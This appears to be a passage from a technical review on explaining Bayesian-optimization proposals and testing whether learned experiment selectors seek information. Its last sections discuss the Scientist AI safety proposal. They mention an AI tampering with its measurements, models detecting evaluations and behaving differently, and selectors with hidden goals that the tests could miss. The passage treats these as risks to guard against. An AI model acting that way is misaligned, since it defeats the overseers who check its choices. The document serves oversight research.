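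The opposing view is that most users cannot tell a useful difference from an error. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations that disagreed. Most were concerned when explanations had different top features, ordered the features differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all thought the sizes of the values could not be compared between methods.

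The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of data. For a neural network with seven input features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some cases. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model, though SHAP and LIME agreed well on images. In 86% of their responses to conflicting explanations, the 24 data scientists surveyed either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they did not know what to do.

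On this evidence, disagreement alone should not make a physicist more confident. *XALIGN* (2026) more cautiously treats agreement as a sign that an explanation is not an artifact of one method, and disagreement as marking a place to investigate. The disagreement may come from interactions, sharp bends in the model or a lack of data. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) requires complementary explanations to add something new and to be coherent with each other. Two bar charts with opposite signs meet that standard only if someone can explain why the signs differ.

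SHAP and LIME both explain the same surrogate, so their explanations can agree perfectly on a relationship that doesn't exist in the laboratory.

### When the explanation changes

An attribution may also change with a new random seed, one more experiment, or a different kernel (the part of a Gaussian process that defines how similar two recipes are). Rodemann and colleagues leave the stability of ShapleyBO under such changes to future work.

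*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) shows how to test for this. Patel used a model that predicts income from census data and replaced people's exact ages with the midpoints of age groups, much as a chemist might round temperatures to the nearest 10 °C. Patel first ran SHAP and LIME repeatedly on the unchanged data to see how much the attributions varied by chance, and counted only larger changes as an effect of the rounding.

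SHAP's value for age changed by more than chance under all six ways of grouping the ages, but LIME's did under only two. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run, although the two methods had different computing budgets. Without the repeated runs, a reader could have mistaken LIME's random variation for an effect.

In between 45% and 94% of the cases, SHAP's value for age changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. The order of the features barely changed, so this may matter less to a chemist who needs only the ranking than to one who reads the exact values. LIME's attributions also changed while the quality of its straight-line fit stayed almost constant, so a good fit does not guarantee a stable explanation.

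A laboratory might apply the same procedure to the impurity example, where the temperature's share was −13. Suppose five new seeds give values between −13.4 and −12.6, but leaving out one experiment and refitting the surrogate gives −6. More random draws would not help, because the explanation depends on that one experiment, which may be worth repeating. The chemist should explain the same recipe each time and separately note whether the refitted program would still propose it.

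GP-SHAP, from Chau and colleagues, gives a range for each share without refitting. But that range assumes the kernel is suitable, so it cannot replace a test with a different kernel.

### What attributions cannot establish

A positive share doesn't show whether increasing a parameter would help, though a chemist may read it as advice to do so. In the temperature example, 100 °C has a share of +12, but raising the temperature to 120 °C would cut the temperature term from 64 to 46. If the terms for 80 and 120 °C were swapped, the average would still be 52 and the share would still be +12, but a hotter reaction would be better.

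Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods, such as Shapley values, whose shares add up to the prediction minus the average and which treat separate terms separately. It assumes that the average includes points away from the one being explained and that the model could take a wide range of shapes. Under these conditions, any attribution can occur with any behavior near the point, so someone who sees only the attribution can do no better than guess whether increasing a parameter would raise or lower the output.

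Neural networks of moderate size meet the condition on shapes, so the result is relevant to the trained surrogate in HL-MBO, the fusion optimizer. A smooth Gaussian process doesn't strictly meet it, because the proof uses functions with sharp corners. But even in a simple family of curves with one adjustable parameter, the sign of the attribution disagreed with that of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

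Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict the effect of changing an input. Predictions from SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. Slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

The theorem doesn't invalidate ShapleyBO's division of a score, but the shares don't show what would happen if the chemist changed a setting. To find that out, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly. In one example with 10 features, about 20,000 evaluations were enough to detect over 90% of the cases where a small change mattered, with no false alarms. A computer can easily make that many predictions with a surrogate, although no laboratory could run that many reactions.

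Taimeskhanov and Garreau reply that the usual requirements for attributions are too restrictive, and read the impossibility result as a consequence of very general assumptions. For smooth models, they prove that methods meeting a similar set of requirements give

attribution = slope × (setting − reference setting) + remainder

and that the remainder is small if the model is close to a straight line. Attributions can then be a fair guide to the effect of a change. Unfortunately, a proposal usually sits at a peak of the acquisition score, where the slope is zero and the whole attribution is remainder.

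Another response is to drop the requirements, as *Prospector Heads* (2024) does for large models. In Bayesian optimization, this would mean losing ShapleyBO's separation of exploitation from exploration, which depends on one of those requirements, linearity.

All these limits apply to honest models, but people can also build a model whose attributions look harmless when its behavior is not.

### An order of tests for a laboratory

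The following order puts the cheapest tests first, apart from saving the predictions, which has to happen before the experiment.

1. Save the surrogate, the proposal's μ and σ, and the acquisition settings in every round.
2. Recalculate the scores of the proposal and its closest rivals, and check that the shares add up.
3. Change each important setting a little in both directions and see what happens to μ, σ and the score. Where this conflicts with the chart, rely on the direct calculation.
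4. Repeat the attribution with new seeds, then with a different average. For mixtures, also compare marginal and conditional values.
5. Refit the surrogate with another kernel and with single experiments left out. If an important share changes sign, don't use it to overrule the proposal.
6. After each batch, compare the results with the saved predictions. If they are consistently too high or the errors are larger than σ allows, correct the surrogate before explaining another proposal.

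## Checking whether a selector is seeking information

A laboratory can check an explanation by repeating the calculation behind a proposal, but this doesn't show the calculation's purpose. The purpose of a confidence bound is clear from its formula. One plan for safer AI would instead use a trained network to choose scientific experiments, and a network has no formula that shows its purpose.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that AI systems with goals of their own could become dangerous. It proposes an alternative, Scientist AI, that would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing any goal. One part would generate theories that fit the observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. A separate network, the experiment generator, would propose experiments likely to show which theory is right, and people would run them.

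To train the generator, a program would pick a possible experiment, a theory, and a result that the theory predicts. It would then calculate

ln [ p(result if this theory is right) / p(result averaged over all theories) ]

The information gain is the average of this quantity over many theories and results. A second network would learn to estimate the gain from a description of the experiment, and the generator would learn to propose experiments with high estimated gain.

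In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that the Predictor, the part that makes predictions, is unlikely to be dangerous. Its training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what happens after people act on its predictions. Separate code that people can inspect would choose actions. The argument covers only the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues say that someone could still use the Predictor in a system that pursues goals.

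The procedure that picks experiments therefore needs its own check. In the worst case, according to the 2025 proposal, a system that designs experiments might tamper with the sources of its information. A more ordinary failure would occur if the second network overrated some kind of experiment. The generator would then learn to propose that kind, and its proposals would score highly but reveal little.

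### Information about what?

A selector seeks information if it favors experiments because they are expected to reduce uncertainty about something. Testing for this requires specifying what the uncertainty is about, such as the yield of every recipe, the identity of the best recipe, or the truth of a hypothesis.

Entropy search is about the best recipe. Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification and exploration-exploitation trade-off in humans*, give its formula, which in words is

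score = uncertainty about the best recipe now − average uncertainty about it after the experiment

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is zero when one recipe is certain to be the best. A program can't calculate the score exactly, so it has to draw many possible yield functions from the surrogate, find the best recipe under each, and estimate how a new result would change which recipe is likely to be best. Predictive entropy search instead calculates how much knowing the best recipe would reduce uncertainty about the result. The two scores are equal in theory but need different approximations. Max-value entropy search replaces the best recipe with the best yield, which is much easier to handle because it is a single number.

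The invented recipes A, B and C from the yield example show how much the choice of question matters. Suppose their yields are independent and a chemist also wants to know which of two equally likely mechanisms the reaction follows. Both mechanisms predict the same yields for A and B, but C should yield 52% under one and 58% under the other, which agrees with its mean of 55 and standard deviation of 3.

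| Information about | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yields of all recipes (information gain) | 0.35 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| Which of the three is best (share of uncertainty removed) | 2% | 67% | 0% |
| Which mechanism is right (share of uncertainty removed) | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Someone who wants the best recipe would learn nothing useful from C, but C is the only experiment that can help settle the mechanism. The experiment generator in Scientist AI is meant to answer questions about mechanism. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with the same purpose, which scores actions by how well they should separate competing models and adds a term for the value of the outcome.

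You can't answer any of these questions directly from the confidence bound, because it includes a bonus for uncertainty whether or not the experiment can reduce that uncertainty. If the measurement noise at B were 20 percentage points instead of 2, the information gain from B would fall from 1.42 to 0.07. B's confidence bound would still be 76, so the rule would still pick B.

In some cases, though, a confidence bound and an entropy rule make the same choice. If max-value entropy search uses a single guess y* for the best yield and ignores noise, it picks the recipe with the smallest value of

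(y* − μ) / σ

With a guess of 75%, this is 2.5 for A and about 1.9 for B, so the rule picks B. With a guess of 72%, it is 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, so the rule picks A. The choice switches at about 73.3%, which corresponds to the multiplier of 1.67 at which the confidence bound switches. An information-seeking rule can choose A, even though A reveals least about the yields as a whole, because testing a recipe that may come close to the best yield is a good way to learn what that yield is.

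The term "exploration" is also imprecise. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that it can mean sampling where uncertainty is high, spreading experiments over distinct regions, or keeping them representative of the data, and that language models may mix these implicitly. A selector that spreads its experiments out may appear to be seeking information without responding to uncertainty at all.

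### Reading the purpose of a fixed rule

If a person wrote the rule, changing μ and σ in its formula shows what it rewards. *Greed is Good* (De Ath, Everson and colleagues, 2019) does this for several common rules. The table adds information gain about the yields.

| Rule | Effect of a higher μ | Effect of a higher σ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound | Raises the score | Raises the score |
| Expected improvement | Raises the score | Raises the score |
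| Probability of improvement | Raises the score | Raises it if μ is below the best result so far, lowers it if μ is above |
| Information gain | None | Raises the score |

Probability of improvement scores a recipe by its chance of beating the best result so far. Recipe A, with μ = 70 and σ = 2, has an 84% chance of beating the current best of 68%. If σ were 4, the chance would fall to 69%. When a recipe's predicted mean is above the best result so far, greater uncertainty lowers its score.

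A rule's description can also mislead. Some researchers put separate weights on the two terms of expected improvement to control exploration. De Ath and colleagues show that the score then rises with both μ and σ only if the first term has between about 18.5% and 50% of the weight. With all the weight on the second term, which people often call the exploration term, the rule favors uncertain recipes with predicted results close to the best so far, rather than simply the most uncertain recipe.

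Once the formula is clear, the remaining questions are about its inputs, μ and σ. Explanations can help check whether they are reasonable and which data they depend on. This also applies to HL-MBO, the fusion optimizer with the trained surrogate. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues wrote its acquisition function by hand and included a small setting, ξ, that encourages exploration by raising the result a candidate has to beat. In the yield example, expected improvement picks A when ξ is zero. With ξ = 5, A would score 0.06 and B would score 0.18, so the rule would pick B. A physicist who knows ξ can work out its effect without knowing what the network has learned about lasers.

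### What attributions leave open in a learned selector

A learned selector has no such formula. *End-to-End Meta-Bayesian Optimisation with Transformer Neural Processes* (Maraval, Grosnit and colleagues, 2023) describes one, called NAP, trained for tasks that included designing antibodies and tuning machine-learning models. NAP is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. It takes in every earlier setting and result, the number of the current experiment and the total budget, then scores each candidate.

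The researchers had no correct scores to train the network on, so they used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries choices and adjusts itself to increase its reward. The reward after each experiment was the best result so far. The network got no reward for information itself, but it could still learn to explore, because an informative experiment early in a campaign can lead to better results later.

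This reward provides little guidance because it rises only when an experiment sets a new record. Maraval and colleagues prove that, when a selector picks at random, the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of experiments. Fifty random experiments would set about 4.5 records on average, counting the first result. Good selectors also set few records, because they find the best setting early. The researchers therefore also trained the network to predict results held back from earlier optimization data. A tester can use these predictions to see where the network is uncertain, but the training doesn't require the network's choices to depend on that uncertainty in any particular way.

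Shapley values can explain any score, including NAP's. Suppose NAP picks recipe B, and an attribution shows that the large amount of catalyst raised its score. The network may have learned that catalyst improves yields, or that results with a lot of catalyst are uncertain and worth testing. It may also score such recipes highly because they happened to do well in its training tasks. The attribution would look the same in all three cases. ShapleyBO can separate predicted value from uncertainty when the score is a confidence bound, because that score is a sum of the two, but NAP's score has no known parts to separate.

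Information-theoretic attributions come closer to answering the question. Rodemann and colleagues cite Watson and colleagues (2023), who use Shapley values to explain a prediction's uncertainty instead of the prediction itself. Shapley values could similarly divide information gain among the parameters, with the average information gain replacing the average score. The resulting chart would show which settings make B informative, but not why the selector chose B, because the chart depends only on the recipe and the surrogate and would be the same for every selector.

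A tester could compare this chart with the attribution of NAP's score. If the catalyst accounts for most of the score but almost none of the information gain, the selector is probably not choosing B for its information. Agreement between the two attributions would be weaker evidence that it is, since the same setting can raise both the uncertainty and the predicted yield.

### Ranking choices by their information gain

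Testing the choices themselves is more direct. The next three tests illustrate this with the invented recipes A, B and C, and are not an established procedure. They need a surrogate that the tester trusts, which a learned selector may not provide.

The simplest test is to rank the candidates by information gain about the reaction and see where the selector's choice ranks. B ranks first, C second and A last. A selector that picks A is greedy in that it puts a high predicted yield ahead of learning about the reaction. It could still be seeking information about the best yield, as the entropy rule with a guess of 72% does, so the tester should repeat the ranking for each quantity that matters.

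Picking B once proves little, because a selector that chose among the three at random would pick it a third of the time. Over many rounds, a tester could compare the selector's average rank with that of known rules given the same data. The comparison matters because even a rule with an exploration bonus often makes cautious choices. In tests by Rodemann and colleagues, the confidence bound picked settings with below-average uncertainty.

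Akke and colleagues made this kind of comparison for language models. They used the same Gaussian process to score the predicted value and uncertainty of each experiment chosen by the language models and by six standard selection methods. The greedy method and directed evolution, which makes small changes to good candidates, chose the least uncertain experiments, while the confidence bound and expected improvement chose the most uncertain.

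The language models tended to avoid uncertainty, and did so more strongly when they reasoned before choosing. Giving them a statistical tool that reported uncertainties moved them about halfway towards the uncertainty-based methods. Also removing the list of past results brought them to the level of Thompson sampling, which draws one possible function from the surrogate and picks its best point.

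A selector's success does not show that it is seeking information. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), the language model Gemma 4 31B searched a list of steels for the best one. In one run it needed 56 rounds, compared with 60 for expected improvement, but it searched differently. Expected improvement sampled widely before concentrating on one region, whereas the language model narrowed its search early and occasionally jumped to a distant candidate.

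### Looking for dominated choices

One recipe dominates another if its μ and σ are both at least as high and at least one is higher. B dominates C because B has a higher predicted yield (60 against 55) and a higher uncertainty (8 against 3). Any rule that rewards both will rank B above C, whatever the weights. A does not dominate C, because C is more uncertain.

This test doesn't require knowing how a selector balances exploration and exploitation. De Ath and colleagues prove that the confidence bound and expected improvement never pick a dominated candidate. If a selector often picks recipes like C, its choices depend on something other than the predicted yield and the uncertainty.

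The reason a selector picks a dominated recipe may be harmless. Probability of improvement can pick one, as it does when it chooses A with σ = 2 over the same recipe with σ = 4. De Ath and colleagues also tested a rule that usually picks the best predicted result but occasionally picks at random from the whole search space, where most candidates are dominated. On one test function, the confidence bound and expected improvement typically finished 2.00 short of the best possible value, while the rule with random picks came within about 0.000001 of it. The random picks probably helped it escape a region where the other rules got stuck.

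People make many dominated choices. In *Explaining Exploration–Exploitation in Humans*, Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti (2022) gave 39 people 20 clicks to find the highest score on a blank screen, on each of ten functions. The share of undominated choices ranged from 9% on one function to 95% on another. The researchers call the other choices "exasperated exploration" and describe them as close to random search. They link this behavior to stress when a player sees no chance of improvement. They used the player's average score to measure stress, but the results were inconsistent. Players with higher average scores made more undominated choices on four functions and fewer on three.

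Random choices did not necessarily make the search worse. The researchers built a program that imitated the players by switching between Bayesian optimization and random picks. It did better than ordinary Bayesian optimization on five of the ten functions, about equally well on two and worse on three.

The result of a dominance test also depends on how the tester measures uncertainty. The 2022 study used the distance from earlier clicks instead of σ. In the 2021 study, Candelieri and colleagues compared several measures, and more human choices counted as undominated with distance. A cutoff can affect the result too. The 2022 study counted a choice as undominated if it was close enough to the set of undominated options. When the researchers rescaled the distances to that set, the share that counted rose from 10% to 31% for one function.

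A tester should use more than one measure and look for a pattern in the dominated choices. If these choices are rare and scattered, the selector may include some random picks. If nearly all of them use the same expensive catalyst, the catalyst itself may be raising the score.

### Adding an imagined result

The third test checks whether a selector becomes less likely to choose an experiment when there is less to learn from it. The tester adds an imagined result to the data, exactly equal to the surrogate's prediction, and runs the selector again.

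For a Gaussian process, this changes the uncertainty but not the predictions. After a result at B, the predicted yield of any recipe x becomes

new μ(x) = μ(x) + w(x) × (result at B − μ(B))

where w(x) depends on how closely the yields of x and B are related. If the imagined result is 60%, the same as the prediction, the bracket is zero and no prediction changes. The uncertainty at B falls as it would after a real experiment:

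new σ² = σ² − σ⁴ / (σ² + σₙ²) = 64 − 64² / 68 = 3.76

This makes σ 1.94 instead of 8. The program must keep the length scale and other settings fixed, because refitting them could change the predictions as well.

The confidence bound of B falls from 76 to 63.9, so the rule switches to A, which still scores 74. The information gain from B falls from 1.42 to 0.33, so a selector that maximizes information about all the yields switches to C. The last row of the table shows a selector that always picks the recipe with the most catalyst, which is B here.

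| What the selector responds to | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound | B | A |
| Information gain about the yields | B | C |
| Amount of catalyst | B | B |

Ranking by information gain would not have distinguished these selectors, because all three start with B. After the imagined result, A has both a higher predicted yield than B (70% against 60%) and a higher σ (2 against 1.94), so a selector that stays with B must be responding to something other than predicted yield or σ.

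Picking the same option again is less suspicious if its predicted yield justified the first pick. Expected improvement first picks A. If the tester adds an imagined result of 70% at A, that becomes the best yield so far, and expected improvement falls to 0.56 for A and 0.40 for B. The rule still picks A, mainly because of A's predicted yield.

The reverse test changes the real results but keeps the list of recipes the same. Since σ doesn't depend on the results when the settings are fixed, a selector that seeks information about all the yields should make the same choice as before. If its choice moves towards the recipes whose yields the tester has raised, it is also seeking good yields.

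The test needs an adjustment for NAP, which also takes the number of the current experiment as input. Adding an imagined result raises that number by one, which could change NAP's choice by itself. As a control, the tester can instead add a repeat of a well-tested recipe with the expected result, which also raises the number by one but provides hardly any information. If NAP stops choosing B in both cases, the number may be the reason. If it stops only after the imagined result at B, it is probably responding to the reduced uncertainty there. The tester should also compare NAP's predictions before and after adding a result, because a neural network's predictions may shift even when the result matches them exactly.

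### Working backwards from the choices

A researcher can also look for the acquisition function that best reproduces a selector's choices, instead of testing for one purpose at a time. Sandholtz, Miyamoto and colleagues (2021) did this in *Inverse Bayesian Optimization* with 28 people, who each played at least 228 rounds of a search game. Players clicked to find an invisible target, and each click earned a higher score the closer it landed.

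The second click was the most revealing because, after the first, a player knew whether the score had gone up or down in one direction but nothing about the direction at right angles to it. Continuing along a line that had raised the score was exploitation, and turning at right angles was exploration. The researchers fitted three standard rules to these clicks and reported a range for each estimate.

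Probability of improvement and the confidence bound fitted most players best. But none of the three rules fitted many of the players well, because these players explored more than the rules allow. The researchers had to extend the rules to describe these players' choices. If they had not checked how well the best rule fitted, they would have given these players a motive that did not match their behavior.

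A tester could run NAP through thousands of simulated campaigns and so collect far more choices from it than from any person. No published study appears to have done this, or to have run the tests above, on a trained acquisition network. The closest evidence comes from studies of language models and people. Even if a rule fit the network's choices well, some doubt about its purpose would remain, because different rules can lead to the same choices, as the confidence bound and max-value entropy search do with A and B.

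### When the tests mislead

All three tests evaluate one experiment at a time, but a good selector may plan ahead. If the reaction's mechanism determines which catalysts are worth trying later, running C first could be sensible with ten experiments left, even though B dominates it. NAP's training rewards results over the whole campaign, so NAP could learn to make such choices. A tester who saw only the dominated choice might mistake it for a fault.

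Costs can also reverse a ranking. If B costs five times as much to run as A or C, its information gain per unit of cost is 0.28, compared with 0.35 for A and 0.59 for C. C is then the best choice for someone who wants to learn about the yields. Before judging the selector's choice, the tester needs to know whether the selector had information about costs.

Experiments with a high predicted information gain may also turn out to yield little information. The microscope described earlier kept measuring spots where the uncertainty stayed high, so its choices would have ranked well by σ. After each batch, the laboratory should check whether the predictions for other recipes have improved as much as the information gain implied. If an experiment generator was trained on estimated gains, this check would also help show which kinds of experiment have overestimated gains.

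Imagined results can create histories unlike any in a network's training data, so an odd choice may show only that the network handles unfamiliar data badly. It is better to add a little random noise to the results and repeat the test many times, because results that match the predictions exactly are also unusual. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some AI models can detect an evaluation and change their behavior, so a more capable selector, such as a language model, might recognize an invented result and choose differently than it would in a real campaign.

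It is hardest to tell whether a selector seeks information for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Active Inference* (2026) describes a simulated agent that prefers outcomes with cheese and can go left, go right or visit a cue. Going left or right first provides no information, while the cue provides one bit, enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. The agent does best to visit the cue first. Someone who saw only that move could not tell whether the agent wanted the information for its own sake or to get the cheese.

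With NAP, a tester can change the remaining budget to help separate the two. In the last experiment of a campaign, information has no further use, so a selector that has learned to maximize the best result should choose by expected improvement and pick A. The same selector might pick B with ten experiments left. A selector that sought information for its own sake would pick B in both cases.

A chemist who wants a better yield needs information only as a means of improving it, so it is good for the selector to switch from B to A at the end. The same switch would be a warning sign in Scientist AI, because its experiment generator is supposed to seek only information. But a selector with a hidden goal outside the campaign could still pick B to the end, since it might use the information afterwards.

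The tests also depend on the recorded results being genuine, so they would miss tampering with the measurements. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests designing each experiment for a hypothetical world in which the AI cannot influence the instruments or its own code, and using a separate safety check to reject dangerous proposals. A laboratory can add a simpler safeguard by repeating some experiments on an instrument the selector does not control.
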